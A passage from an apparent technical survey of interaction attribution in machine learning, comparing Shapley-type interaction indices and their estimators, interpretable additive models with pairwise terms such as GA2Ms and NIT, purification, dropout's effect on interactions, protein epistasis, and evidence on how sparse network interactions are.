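Grabisch and Roubens required recursion, which extends the idea behind the double difference. The score of the pair x1 and x2 must equal the score of x1 when x2 is always present, minus the score of x1 when x2 is always masked. Dhamdhere and colleagues required interaction distribution, under which a pure interaction among many inputs must not affect the scores of sets smaller than the chosen order. Tsai and colleagues required the scores to fit the payoffs as closely as possible.

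| Index | Keeps | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | Recursion, interaction distribution | Efficiency, unless the list includes every order |
| Shapley interaction index | Recursion | Efficiency, interaction distribution |
| n-Shapley values | Efficiency, and the Shapley interaction index for the largest sets | Recursion, interaction distribution |
| Shapley–Taylor | Efficiency, interaction distribution | Recursion, best fit |
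| Faith-Shap | Efficiency, best fit | Recursion, interaction distribution |

A related family, named after John Banzhaf, gives all contexts the same weight. It also gives up efficiency.

### The case for each index

Dhamdhere and colleagues use the function x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1x2x3 to argue against the Shapley interaction index. They expect each input to have a main effect of 1 and the three pairs to share c. Shapley–Taylor gives this result, with c/3 for each pair. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, for a total of 1.5c. Subtracting these pair scores from the Shapley values, as n-Shapley values do, leaves a main effect of 1 − c/6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but its own formula gives 1 − c/6.) If c is 12, the main effect is −1, even though adding an input never lowers the output. The excess grows with the number of inputs in the interaction. For a product of ten inputs, the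 scores of the 45 pairs total 5 instead of 1.

Their other example is a majority vote among three inputs, where the output is 1 if at least two are present. The Shapley interaction index of every pair is zero, which they find implausible for a function that depends so much on combinations. The double difference of a pair is 1 when the third input is absent and −1 when it is present, and these values cancel, as they do in parity. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3 only because it weights the absent case twice as heavily, and this value doesn't show that the interaction changes sign.

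Tsai and colleagues object to the special role of the baseline in Shapley–Taylor. They describe a task for 11 people that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, and each pair loses 0.2 through friction. Five people therefore earn 5 − 10 × 0.2 = 3, while all 11 earn 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. One person alone earns nothing, so Shapley–Taylor gives every individual a score of 0. Efficiency then forces the pair scores to be 0 as well, even though every group of two to ten people earns something.

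Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.19, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the description. For five people, these scores predict about 2.9. But for one person, they predict 0.95 instead of 0, a case that Shapley–Taylor describes exactly.

The scores for x1x2x3 involve the same trade-off.

| Inputs present | Output | Predicted from Shapley–Taylor | Predicted from Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
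| One | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Two | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The squared errors over the six partly masked records add up to 1/3 for Shapley–Taylor and 1/6 for Faith-Shap, so Faith-Shap predicts better overall. But its −1/6 is a coefficient in an approximate formula, not the effect of any input, and it makes sense only together with the pair scores.

The choice of method depends on the question. Finding which exact combination of inputs produced the output requires the dividends, up to a high enough order. Shapley–Taylor is suited to dividing the output without crediting an input for anything it can't do alone. Faith-Shap is suited to producing a short formula for what happens when inputs are missing. The Shapley interaction index measures whether one input tends to strengthen or weaken another, and its scores don't need to add up for that purpose.

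The indices differ only in how they handle interactions above the chosen order. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap all equal the dividends if the function has no such interactions. For "not good", all three give 2, −0.5 and −3 at order two. So if two of these indices differ at order two, the network must have interactions of order three or higher.

### The number of masked runs

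An exact calculation for n inputs needs the output for every possible masking, which takes 2^n runs of the network. Fourteen words take 16,384 runs, and 30 take more than a billion. Every index is calculated from the same outputs, so the choice of index doesn't change the number of runs.

The original way to compute the Shapley interaction index and Shapley–Taylor with fewer runs is to sample random orders of the inputs instead of using all of them. This wastes information, because each double difference requires several runs but updates the score of only one pair.

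Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, rearranged the formulas so that every run updates every score. They write an index as a weighted sum of the outputs for all maskings. The weight of an output depends only on how many inputs are present and how many of them belong to the set in question. With three inputs, for example, the output with x1 and x3 present enters the Shapley interaction index of the pair x1 and x3 with weight 1/2, and the index of each other pair with weight −1/2. The method works as follows:

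1. Run the network on the maskings that keep almost none or almost all of the inputs, as far as the budget allows.
2. Draw the remaining maskings at random, with known probabilities.
3. Multiply each output by its weight for each set, and divide the sampled ones by their probability.
4. Average the sampled results and add the exact part.

SHAP-IQ's estimates are right on average, and the spread of the samples indicates how far off they may be. Fumagalli and colleagues tested the method on a language network with 50 film reviews of 14 words each and on an image classifier with 50 pictures, each divided into 14 regions. These inputs were small enough for them to calculate the exact scores for comparison. SHAP-IQ was clearly more accurate than sampling random orders for the Shapley interaction index and Shapley–Taylor. For Faith-Shap, it was less accurate than a regression on sampled maskings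 when tested on the language network, but more accurate on an artificial function with 30 inputs.

Tsai and colleagues had already counted the runs the regression needs to bring the average squared error of the pair scores below 0.001, and had shown that the number is small.

| Method | Film reviews, 15 words | Bank customers, 17 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 32,768 | 131,072 |
| Shapley interaction index, random orders | 3,960 | 10,422 |
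| Shapley–Taylor, random orders | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Faith-Shap, regression | 887 | 894 |

Each index had its own estimator, so the table reflects the estimators as much as the indices. An average squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.03. That hardly matters for the strongest interaction found in "I have Never forgot this movie", 0.818 between "Never" and "forgot", but it could hide a weak interaction or make one appear where none exists.

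The best estimator of interactions depends on the problem. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) describes a software package with seven interaction estimators and 100 benchmark games from different areas of machine learning. Regression methods did best at explaining single predictions, but lost accuracy when high-order interactions dominated. Methods that group the sets by size did best at estimating the value of each training example, probably because the amount of training data affects the payoff. Muschalik and colleagues recommend n-Shapley values as a default. In their tests, adding scores for pairs of inputs to the single-input scores made the explanations much more faithful.

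Including interactions can help even when only single-input scores are of interest. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to the regression that estimates Shapley values, which makes the estimates more accurate. It also explains an older trick of running each sampled masking together with its opposite, so that the inputs masked in one run are present in the other. This is equivalent to including all pairs in the regression.

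A newer approach trains a simple model to imitate the network. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, call their version ProxySHAP:

1. Run the network on a sample of maskings.
2. Train boosted decision trees to predict its output from which inputs are present.
3. Calculate the interaction scores of the trees exactly.
4. If it is worthwhile, estimate the scores of the trees' prediction errors with the SHAP-IQ formula, and add them.

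Step 3 is fast because each path through a tree is a rule such as "x1 and x2 present, x5 masked", and a formula gives the scores of each rule. Inputs that never share a path have no interaction in the trees. Step 4 relies on linearity because the network's output is the trees' prediction plus their error, so its scores are the sum of the scores for those two parts. Without this step, the scores describe the trees rather than the network and can stay wrong even after the network has been run on every masking.

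However, the correction adds noise. Thies and colleagues prove that, for interactions of order k ≥ 2 among n inputs, the bound on its variance grows in proportion to n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs. With 10,000 runs, this ratio is 0.003 for pairs among 30 inputs but 1 for triples among 100. They therefore recommend the correction for fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of runs is far above n^(k−1). When they explained how a network matched pictures with captions, using about 60 to 72 inputs, the correction took ten times as long and did not improve the results.

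Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than the earlier methods, often by several orders of magnitude. Many of the models in the tabular tests were boosted trees, which are easy for other trees to imitate. But Thies and colleagues also found an advantage on language, image and graph networks, so the use of boosted trees can't explain the whole result.

Sampling maskings introduces error, and so does masking by averaging over real records, because each payoff is then an estimate. A dividend of order seven combines 128 of these estimates. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, in which the output alternates between 0 and 1 like the colours of the squares. They could estimate a three-way checkerboard precisely. With seven inputs they could detect the interaction but not measure it precisely, even with very large samples, and small samples produced false interactions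 of lower order.

### Substitution and switching off

Even an exact score can be hard to interpret. Tsai and colleagues found a positive interaction of 0.357 between "appalling" and "waste" in a review that called a film a "truly appalling waste of space", although the network judged the review negative. The likely explanation is the same as for "bad awful" in the previous section. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that most of the influential pairs in a model of house prices had interactions opposite in sign to their main effects, and called such inputs substitutes. Muschalik and colleagues state as a general rule that a negative interaction indicates redundancy.

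In August 2026, Oh showed that a negative interaction can arise when an input's effect is blocked, as well as when another input substitutes for it. Two switches that can each turn on the same lamp are substitutes, because once one is on, the other changes nothing. A switch also changes nothing during a power cut, but then the lack of power blocks its effect and nothing replaces it.

Oh's example uses OR and AND functions whose inputs are equally likely to be 0 or 1, and masking an input averages over these two values. The table compares OR at x1 = 1, x2 = 1 with AND at x1 = 1, x2 = 0.

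| | OR at (1,1) | AND at (1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Output, both inputs present | 1 | 0 |
| Output, only x1 present | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output, only x2 present | 1 | 0 |
| Output, both masked | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Double difference | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Effect of x1 alone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Effect of x1 with x2 present | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of x2 alone | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The double difference and both effects of x1 are the same in the two cases, and only the last row differs. In OR, x2 alone raises the output as much as x1 would, so it substitutes for x1. In AND, the value of x2 lowers the output and leaves x1 with no effect.

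Oh uses this comparison to label every input in a prediction. The method calculates the effect of each input alone, its effect with all the other inputs present, and the effect of all the others without it. It averages each effect over random records, then applies the following rules from top to bottom.

| Label | Rule | Example for x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Both effects of the input are negligible | An input the network ignores |
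| Standalone | The two effects are about the same | Any additive function |
| Reversed | The two effects have opposite signs | 2x1 − 3x1x2 with x2 above 0.8 |
| Amplified | The effect is larger with the others present | AND at (1,1) |
| Redundant | The effect is smaller, and the others alone supply at least half of what it lost | OR at (1,1) |
| Gated | The effect is smaller, and the others don't make up for it | AND at (1,0) |

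By default, an effect counts as negligible if it is below a tenth of the output's standard deviation.

To test the labels, Oh trained random forests, boosted trees and neural networks on functions with known behaviour, such as AND, OR and the larger of two inputs. The next table shows how often each method correctly identified x1's behaviour. The first method uses only the Shapley value and the pair's interaction score. The last applies Oh's rules to Shapley-type scores and takes the other inputs' total score as their effect.

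| True behaviour | Interaction score only | Oh's method | Oh's rules with Shapley-type scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Reversed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Amplified | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Redundant | 0% | 74% | 89% |
| Gated | 0% | 76% | 73% |

The two zeros partly reflect the scoring, since a method that called every such case redundant would get all the redundant ones right and all the gated ones wrong, but it still couldn't tell them apart. The last column shows that Shapley-type scores can also provide the missing information if the input is compared with the rest of the record, instead of looking only at the interaction.

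The labels depend on the threshold for what counts as negligible. With the default threshold, labels from the trained models matched labels from the true functions in 95% of cases. With a threshold ten times smaller, they matched in only 60% to 70% of cases, because small irregularities in the trained models then counted as interactions.

Oh also applied the method to models of medical insurance charges, wine quality, house prices and bicycle rentals. Oh compared pairs of inputs that had clear labels and nearly identical SHAP scores, and 45% to 57% of the pairs had different labels. In an insurance model, smoking had a large effect by itself, and the sign of its interaction with the other inputs changed at a body-mass index of 30.

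A label describes how an input behaves with all the others taken together, so it doesn't identify which ones the input interacts with. If one input replaces x1 and another amplifies it, the two effects can partly cancel, and x1 still gets a single label. To find the interacting pairs, Oh ranks the inputs by the average size of their interaction with the rest, then calculates double differences among the top twelve. This takes 66 pairs however many inputs the model has.

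## Networks built so that their interactions can be plotted, 2013 to 2026

The indices in the previous section describe models that could learn interactions of any order. Another approach restricts the model before training, so that it can learn only main effects and interactions between two inputs. Each main effect can be drawn as a curve, and each interaction as a heat map, a grid whose colours show the pair's contribution for each combination of values. These plots make up the whole model, so nobody needs a separate method to explain it.

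### Additive models with selected pairs

Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, proposed models of the form

g(expected output) = Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj),

which they called GA2Ms. When the output is a probability, g converts it to a logit. Each f is a curve or surface built from many small decision trees, and training determines its shape.

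The second sum contains only selected pairs. To choose them, Lou and colleagues developed a ranking method called FAST:

1. Fit the main effects, and subtract their predictions from the targets.
2. For each pair, cut the range of each input in two. This gives four quadrants. Predict the average remainder in each.
3. Try every position of the two cuts, and keep the one with the smallest squared error.
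4. Rank the pairs by how much this reduces the error.

When the two inputs to AND are fair coin flips, the main effects leave a remainder of 1/4 where the inputs agree and −1/4 where they differ. One cut between 0 and 1 on each input reproduces the remainders for all four input combinations exactly, so the pair ranks high.

Running totals let FAST test each cut quickly. On 10,000 simulated records with 11 interacting pairs, FAST ranked ten of them above all other pairs in less than a second, after about ten seconds spent mostly on fitting the main effects. Additive Groves ranked all 11 correctly but took almost a week.

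FAST evaluates each pair separately, so correlated inputs can produce false interactions. If x1 and x2 interact and x6 is nearly a copy of x1, then x2 and x6 also seem to interact. Lou and colleagues found that fitting all the selected pairs together largely corrects this, because the false pair's contribution shrinks once the true pair is in the model.

They compared GA2Ms on ten datasets with random forests, which can use interactions of any order. The table gives the average error relative to a model with main effects only.

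| Model | Five tasks with numerical outputs | Five classification tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 1.52 | 1.79 |
| Main effects only | 1 | 1 |
| GA2M | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Pairs closed most of the gap, but five of the GA2Ms contained 1,000 pairs each, and few people would study that many heat maps. The averages also don't show that pairs fell clearly short on the printed letters, where NID had reported a single interaction among all 16 inputs. Pairs cut the error rate there from 17.8% to 8.6%, but the random forest reached 6.2%.

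### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers considered them too dangerous to use. A simpler, rule-based model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. This pattern was in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. Treating them at home because of the model's prediction would have put them in danger. The networks had presumably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else they had learned.

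Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They set the number of pairs at 10, out of 1,035 possible, by testing on held-back parts of the training data. On new patients, the GA2M had an AUC of 0.858, against 0.854 for main effects only and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, so the restricted model came close to them. Most of its gain over logistic regression came from the curved main effects rather than the pairs.

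The plot for asthma showed the lower risk at once, and an expert can delete or redraw the plot. Caruana and colleagues also found lower risks for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and suspected the same cause.

One of the ten heat maps showed how age and cancer interact. Its values were highest for the youngest patients with cancer and fell with age, but they rose with age for patients without cancer. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the difference between childhood and adult cancers explains this.

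A heat map like this one shows only the pair's term. The main effect of age rises by about 0.6 on the logit scale between patients under 50 and those over 85. For cancer patients, the pair's term falls over the same range, so a doctor has to add the values from the two plots to see whether total risk goes up or down. Readers may also struggle with the heat map itself, as students did when Hood and colleagues tested them on similar coloured graphs.

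Caruana and colleagues trained a second GA2M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The model had 4,456 terms, too many to inspect, so they showed only the terms that contributed most to each patient's predicted risk. For a single patient, each term is one number, and usually fewer than 100 of them matter.

### Limiting the order inside a neural network

GA2Ms use decision trees, whose plots have jagged steps. *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)* (Tsang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced a neural network with the same kind of structure, made of 20 separate blocks whose outputs are added together. Each block has a gate for every input, and training pushes each gate towards 0 (closed) or 1 (open). A block with three open gates can contain an interaction of order three at most.

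The training penalty has two parts. One is how far the largest number of open gates in any block exceeds a chosen limit K. The other is proportional to the average number of open gates in the blocks in use. Once these numbers settle, the gates stay fixed and the network trains again without the penalty. Training therefore selects the pairs, without a separate ranking step such as FAST.

The first two columns of the next table give the typical error in standard deviations of the output, where lower is better. The third gives the AUC for predicting a return to intensive care, where higher is better.

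| Model | Californian house prices | Bicycle rentals | Return to intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects only | 0.506 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| GA2M | 0.435 | 0.307 | 0.73 |
| NIT, K = 2 | 0.448 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| NIT, K = 4 | 0.43 | 0.240 | 0.76 |
| Unrestricted network | 0.445 | 0.22 | 0.77 |

Pairs were enough for the house prices and nearly enough for the hospital data. For bicycle rentals, squaring the errors shows that NIT with pairs left about 10% of the variance unexplained, twice as much as the unrestricted network. Raising K to 4 recovered most of the difference, but a heat map can't show an interaction among four inputs. NIT needed blocks with up to 20 inputs to match an unrestricted network at telling cats from deer in small photographs.

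Tsang and colleagues warn that a network may learn the wrong interactions during training. Some of their hospital plots looked implausible, including one in which patients with a higher mortality score were less likely to return. The researchers checked the records and found the same pattern, so the network had at least described its data correctly.

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, left out interactions. Their model has a separate deep network for each input and adds the networks' outputs. Mandel and Barnett, in *Permutation-Based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, trace the idea to William Potts, who did the same in 1999 with networks of one hidden layer. Agarwal and colleagues report that their models predict better than logistic regression and shallow decision trees, and about as well as the best additive models made of trees. But no additive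 model can represent AND or XOR, however deep its networks are.

Later designs include pairs of inputs again. GAMI-Net (Yang and colleagues, 2021) has a small network for each main effect and each selected pair. Like FAST, it ranks pairs by how much they explain of what the main effects miss, but it considers a pair only if at least one of its inputs has a main effect worth keeping. This saves time and makes the model easier to read, but it would exclude a balanced XOR, whose inputs have no main effects. NODE-GA2M (2022) uses decision trees that train like a neural network. Each tree uses at most two inputs, selected during training.

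### One function, several sets of plots

Even a model that consists entirely of plots can mislead its readers, because different plots can give the same predictions. The next table shows the AND function written in three ways, each with two columns that add up to the output.

| x1, x2 | Output | A: constant and main effects | A: pair | B: constant and main effects | B: pair | C: constant and main effects | C: pair |
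|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

In version A, the inputs do nothing separately and the pair raises the output. In version B, each input raises the output by 1 and the pair only lowers it. A reader would call the interaction positive from A's heat map but might call it negative from B's. Yet the double difference of the pair column is 1 in all three versions, because moving a main effect into or out of the pair doesn't change it.

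The choice of version also matters when experts edit a model. Deleting the main effect of x1 changes nothing in A, but in B it lowers the output by 1 whenever x1 is 1. An expert who deletes the plot for asthma could therefore get a different model depending on how training happened to divide asthma's effect between that plot and any pairs that include it.

### Purification

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, proposed moving as much as possible out of the pairs and into the main effects. Their algorithm starts from any version:

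1. For each row of the pair's table, calculate the average, weighted by how common each combination is. Subtract it from the row, and add it to the main effect of the input that labels the rows.
2. Do the same for the columns and the other input.
3. Repeat until every row and column averages zero.
4. Move the average of each main effect into the constant.

In version A, the row for x1 = 0 contains 0 and 0, and the row for x1 = 1 contains 0 and 1. When the combinations are equally common, the row averages are 0 and 1/2. Subtracting each row's average from its entries leaves 0 and 0 in the first row and −1/2 and 1/2 in the second. The columns now average −1/4 and 1/4, and subtracting those averages gives the pair column of version C. Starting from version B gives the same result.

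Version C is the functional ANOVA of the AND function, so it is the only version that meets these conditions for a given distribution of inputs. With higher-order interactions, the algorithm starts with the largest sets of variables and moves their averages down one order at a time. The algorithm never changes the model's predictions. If inputs are correlated, correcting the columns disturbs the rows again, so the algorithm may need several rounds.

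Lengerich and colleagues applied the algorithm to boosted trees that predict Californian house prices. Before purification, the heat map of latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, where there are no houses. The map alone did not give the predicted price, because the model's separate effects of latitude and longitude had to be added to it. After purification, the map no longer showed the most expensive property in the ocean.

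GA2Ms need less correction because they fit the main effects first. In a GA2M that predicts deaths in intensive care, correction hardly changed the curve for age, but the curve for urea in the blood, an input with many interactions, changed noticeably and became less smooth. The irregularities were already in the model's pair terms before the correction.

Purification can also change the conclusion drawn from an experiment. Wright, Ziegler and König tested whether random forests detect interactions between genes on several kinds of simulated data. One kind contained only the product x1·x2, and another, which they called synergistic, contained x1 + x2 + x1·x2. After purification, the interactions are equally strong in both, but the main effects are three times as strong in the second. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that the forests found interactions more easily when the inputs had strong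 main effects, which is a more favourable result than the original.

Like any functional ANOVA, the purified split depends on the distribution of the inputs. Lengerich and colleagues compared the real frequencies of the input combinations with equal frequencies and with a mixture of the two. In a model of COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, the choice of distribution considerably changed the strength of the main effects.

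### Dropout weakens high-order interactions

Dropout, a common training technique, also discourages interactions without ruling any out. It sets each input or hidden unit to zero with probability p at every training step. It was designed to stop hidden units from relying on particular combinations of other units.

Suppose a model has to learn x1·x2, with inputs of −1 or 1, by choosing c in the formula c·x1·x2. During training, dropout removes each input with probability p = 0.5 and, as is usual, doubles the inputs that survive to keep their average size the same. Both inputs survive in a quarter of the steps, and the prediction is then 4c·x1·x2. In all other steps it is zero, whatever c is. The best choice is therefore c = 1/4, which makes the prediction correct when both inputs survive. When training ends and dropout stops, the model outputs only a quarter of the interaction. By the same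 reasoning, it would keep half of a main effect and a sixteenth of a product of four inputs.

*Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2020) derived the general factor, which is (1 − p)^k for an interaction of order k. They also showed that dropout slows the learning of high-order interactions by this factor. When dropout acts on hidden units instead of inputs, k counts hidden units.

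They argue that this balances the growing number of possible interactions. The balance is only rough. With 25 inputs, there are 25 main effects and 12,650 possible four-way interactions. Multiplying by the factor for p = 0.5 reduces these to 12.5 and about 790, so high-order interactions still have more opportunities to fit noise.

In one set of experiments, networks with three hidden layers learned from 1,500 records in which the target was pure noise, so every effect they learned was false. More dropout reduced these effects, especially the high-order ones. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, did this only weakly, and at strengths above 0.2 the networks learned only a constant.

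However, dropout can't distinguish false interactions from real ones. Lengerich and colleagues added k new inputs to a collection of newsgroup messages, and a new category that was correct only when all k inputs exceeded 0.5. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.25 for k = 2 and 0.125 for k = 3. For bicycle rentals in New York, where real interactions between hours and days affect demand, the best rate was zero.

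*Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* reaches the same conclusion with an interaction measure from game theory, and proposes penalizing interactions directly in the training objective. Neither technique limits the order of interactions. A network trained with dropout can still contain an interaction among ten inputs, so heat maps of its pairwise interactions may be incomplete.

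### When three or more inputs interact

How much accuracy a model loses when its interactions are limited to two inputs depends on the function. Three-input parity is the worst case, because a model with main effects and pairs can do no better than predicting 0.5 for every record. For an AND of three fair coins, the main effects and the pairs each account for 3/7 of the variance and the three-way term for 1/7, so the best model with pairs would explain 86% of the variance. It would predict 7/8 when all three inputs are 1, and 1/8 or −1/8 otherwise. These predictions are fairly accurate, but a reader would see three separate heat maps and no sign that the output is 1 only when all three inputs are 1.

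Protein research provides some of the most direct evidence on how often interactions among three or more variables matter. Biologists change several amino acids in a protein, measure how well thousands of variants work, and call interactions between the changes epistasis. Park and colleagues reanalysed 20 such datasets in *Simplicity of protein sequence function relationships*. Main effects, pairwise interactions and a simple curve to account for the limited range of the measurements explained a median of 96% of the variance, and at least 92% in every dataset.

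*Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* disputes this reading. When many variants don't work at all and give the same low measurement, Park and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the instrument. The reply argues that it often indicates a real high-order interaction, for example when a protein binds its target only after several changes that have no effect separately.

Part of this disagreement is about the scale of the output. The function ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2), with inputs of 0 or 1, outputs 1 when all three inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. We can describe it as three main effects with a floor at zero, or as a three-way interaction. Both descriptions fit the outputs, so choosing between them requires knowing whether the floor comes from the measuring instrument or from the protein.

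Sethi and Zou, in *Importance of higher-order epistasis in protein sequence-function relationships*, studied larger proteins with a network whose maximum interaction order they can set. They modified the transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, whose "attention" layers combine information from different positions in a sequence. They removed the other nonlinear steps from these layers, so that each layer can at most double the order. One layer allows interactions between pairs, two allow interactions up to order four, and three allow up to order eight. A final S-shaped curve converts the network's output to the scale of the measurements.

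Comparing the predictions of these versions on new variants shows how much each range of orders contributes. Main effects and the final curve explained more than 55% of the variance in ten datasets, and about 90% in several. Orders three to eight accounted for between almost none and about 60% of the variance that interactions added. Their share was largest for the abundance of the protein segment GRB2-SH3, where they explained 15% of the total variance.

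Higher-order interactions mattered more for unfamiliar variants. In data on the shell of a virus, pairwise interactions explained most of the interaction effects for variants similar to the training examples. For variants that differed from those examples at more than ten positions on average, nearly all of the improvement came from interactions of orders three to eight. A model limited to pairs can therefore look sufficient in an ordinary test and still fail on the new proteins an engineer wants to design.

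The limit reduced accuracy only slightly. An ordinary transformer explained at most one percentage point more of the variance than the version with three layers. But a peer reviewer objected that the interactions inside the network remain opaque, and a limit of eight doesn't make them easy to plot. For the 34 positions in GRB2-SH3, Sethi and Zou calculated the contribution of each pair, triple and set of four. At each order, the top 10% of the sets explained about half of the variance. That 10% amounts to 56 pairs, but about 600 triples and 4,600 sets of four.

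Networks also recover these higher orders less reliably. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) compares how well several protein models reproduce measured interactions of each order. The neural networks did much better than a linear model on main effects and pairwise interactions, but they were weaker and more variable at order three and especially at order four. A model designed to represent interactions explicitly was not significantly better than the other networks at these orders.

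## Finding interactions among hundreds of inputs in large models, 2022 to 2026

A film review of 300 words contains 44,850 pairs of words and about 4.5 million triples, so even a list of pair scores would be too long to read.

The search becomes much easier if only a few sets of words matter. Suppose that a text has 100 words and that a single set of at most five words affects the output. There are about 79 million such sets, and finding the right one could require testing them all. But if each test showed which half of the remaining candidates contained the right set, 27 tests would be enough, because 2^27 is about 134 million. Masking can provide such tests, since each run of the network reflects many interactions at once. The savings depend on whether the interactions in trained networks are sparse.

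### Evidence that interactions are sparse

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, calculated the Harsanyi dividends of every set of inputs for eight kinds of network, on tables, images and three-dimensional shapes. They found that a few dividends were large and most were close to zero. They counted a dividend as salient if it exceeded 5% of the largest. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) reports the same pattern.

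These experiments had to use few inputs, because each added input doubles the number of dividends. For the three-dimensional shapes, Ren and colleagues treated a whole part, such as the front wheel of a motorbike, as one input.

They also proved that a network has relatively few salient dividends under three conditions:

- It has no interactions above some order.
- Its average output rises as more inputs are unmasked.
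- Its confidence doesn't fall too sharply when inputs are masked.

Parity violates the second condition. If all ten inputs of a parity function are 1 and masking sets them to 0, unmasking them one at a time makes the output alternate between 1 and 0. All 1,023 dividends are then nonzero, and the largest has magnitude 512. To check the first condition, Ren and colleagues measured dividends in three language models with up to 7 billion parameters on reading-comprehension texts, and found that high-order dividends were usually close to zero. The other two conditions concern masked inputs, so the proof applies only to networks whose outputs meet those conditions when parts of the input are missing.

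The 5% threshold could also exclude many small dividends that have a large sum. If the largest dividend is 1 and 900 others are 0.02 each, none of the 900 is salient, but together they add up to 18. Ren and colleagues address this by showing that the salient dividends alone can reproduce the outputs for randomly masked inputs.

How sparse the interactions look also depends on how we define them. A dividend describes an AND term, which counts only when all the inputs in a set are present. Some later methods also allow OR terms, which count when at least one input in the set is present. With two possible terms for every set, the same outputs have many exact descriptions, and a method can choose one with few terms. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) found that such a method gave sparser interactions than the original dividends.

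Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, usually found 50 to 150 AND and OR terms per input text. They tracked these terms while fine-tuning language models (training them further on a specialised dataset). Fine-tuning removed many of the terms within about 1,000 steps. Roughly half of the removed terms had raised the score of the target words and half had lowered it, so their effects largely cancelled. The removed terms also tended to be of high order and were often absent from other language models. Zhang and colleagues regard most of them as noise, so even a short list of interactions can include many that do little to explain how the network solves its task.

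### Interactions with half the inputs present

The double difference of a pair can change with the number of other inputs present. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, measured this as follows:

1. Choose a pair of inputs and a number m.
2. Unmask m of the other inputs, and calculate the pair's double difference.
3. Average the double difference over the possible choices of those m inputs.
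4. Take the absolute value, and average it over pairs and records.

They call m the order of the interaction. Order usually means the number of interacting variables, but here that number is always two, and only the context grows as m increases.

The averages were large when fewer than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the inputs were present, and small when about half were. Deng and colleagues found this U shape in image classifiers, language networks such as BERT, and networks for three-dimensional shapes and tables. It appeared by the tenth pass through the training data and hardly changed after that. They concluded that networks learn low-order and high-order interactions easily but have difficulty learning middle-order ones.

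Their explanation starts from the number of contexts. With 12 inputs, a pair has one context with no other input present, one with all ten present, and 252 with five present. Each training step changes the network's weights, and part of that change can be traced to the pair's double differences. If the changes for different contexts point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel in the average. Deng and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the strength of learning is proportional to

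(n − m − 1) / √C(n − 2, m),

where n is the number of inputs and C(n − 2, m) is the number of contexts. For 12 inputs, the strength relative to m = 0 is 0.03 at m = 5 and 0.09 at m = 10.

For real networks with hundreds of inputs, the formula predicts almost no learning of middle-order interactions, a far deeper dip than the measured one. Deng and colleagues therefore set n much lower than the actual number of inputs, arguing that networks learn redundant features. The formula then fits the measurements closely, but n becomes a number they can adjust.

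More basically, the same cancellation would produce a U even in a function that has learned nothing. Suppose the output for each masking of 12 inputs is an independent random number. A pair's double difference, averaged over the 252 contexts that keep five of the other ten inputs, is then typically √252, or about 16, times smaller than in a single context. The U shape alone therefore can't show that some interactions are harder for networks to learn. It may only mean that a pair's double difference varies more, and cancels more, when half of its context is missing.

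The large values at the right end of the U are consistent with the finding that high-order dividends are small. If a network computes x1·x2, the double difference of that pair is 1 in every context, including the one with all other inputs present. Deng and colleagues would count the value in that full context as a high-order interaction, but the network's only nonzero dividend has order two.

They also changed the shape of the curve by adding terms to the training objective. Networks that relied on small contexts predicted new data better and were harder to fool with tiny changes to the input, while those that relied on large contexts fitted their training data better. These differences are stronger evidence than the U-shaped curve that the measure captures something about how networks behave.

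### Decoding interactions from signs

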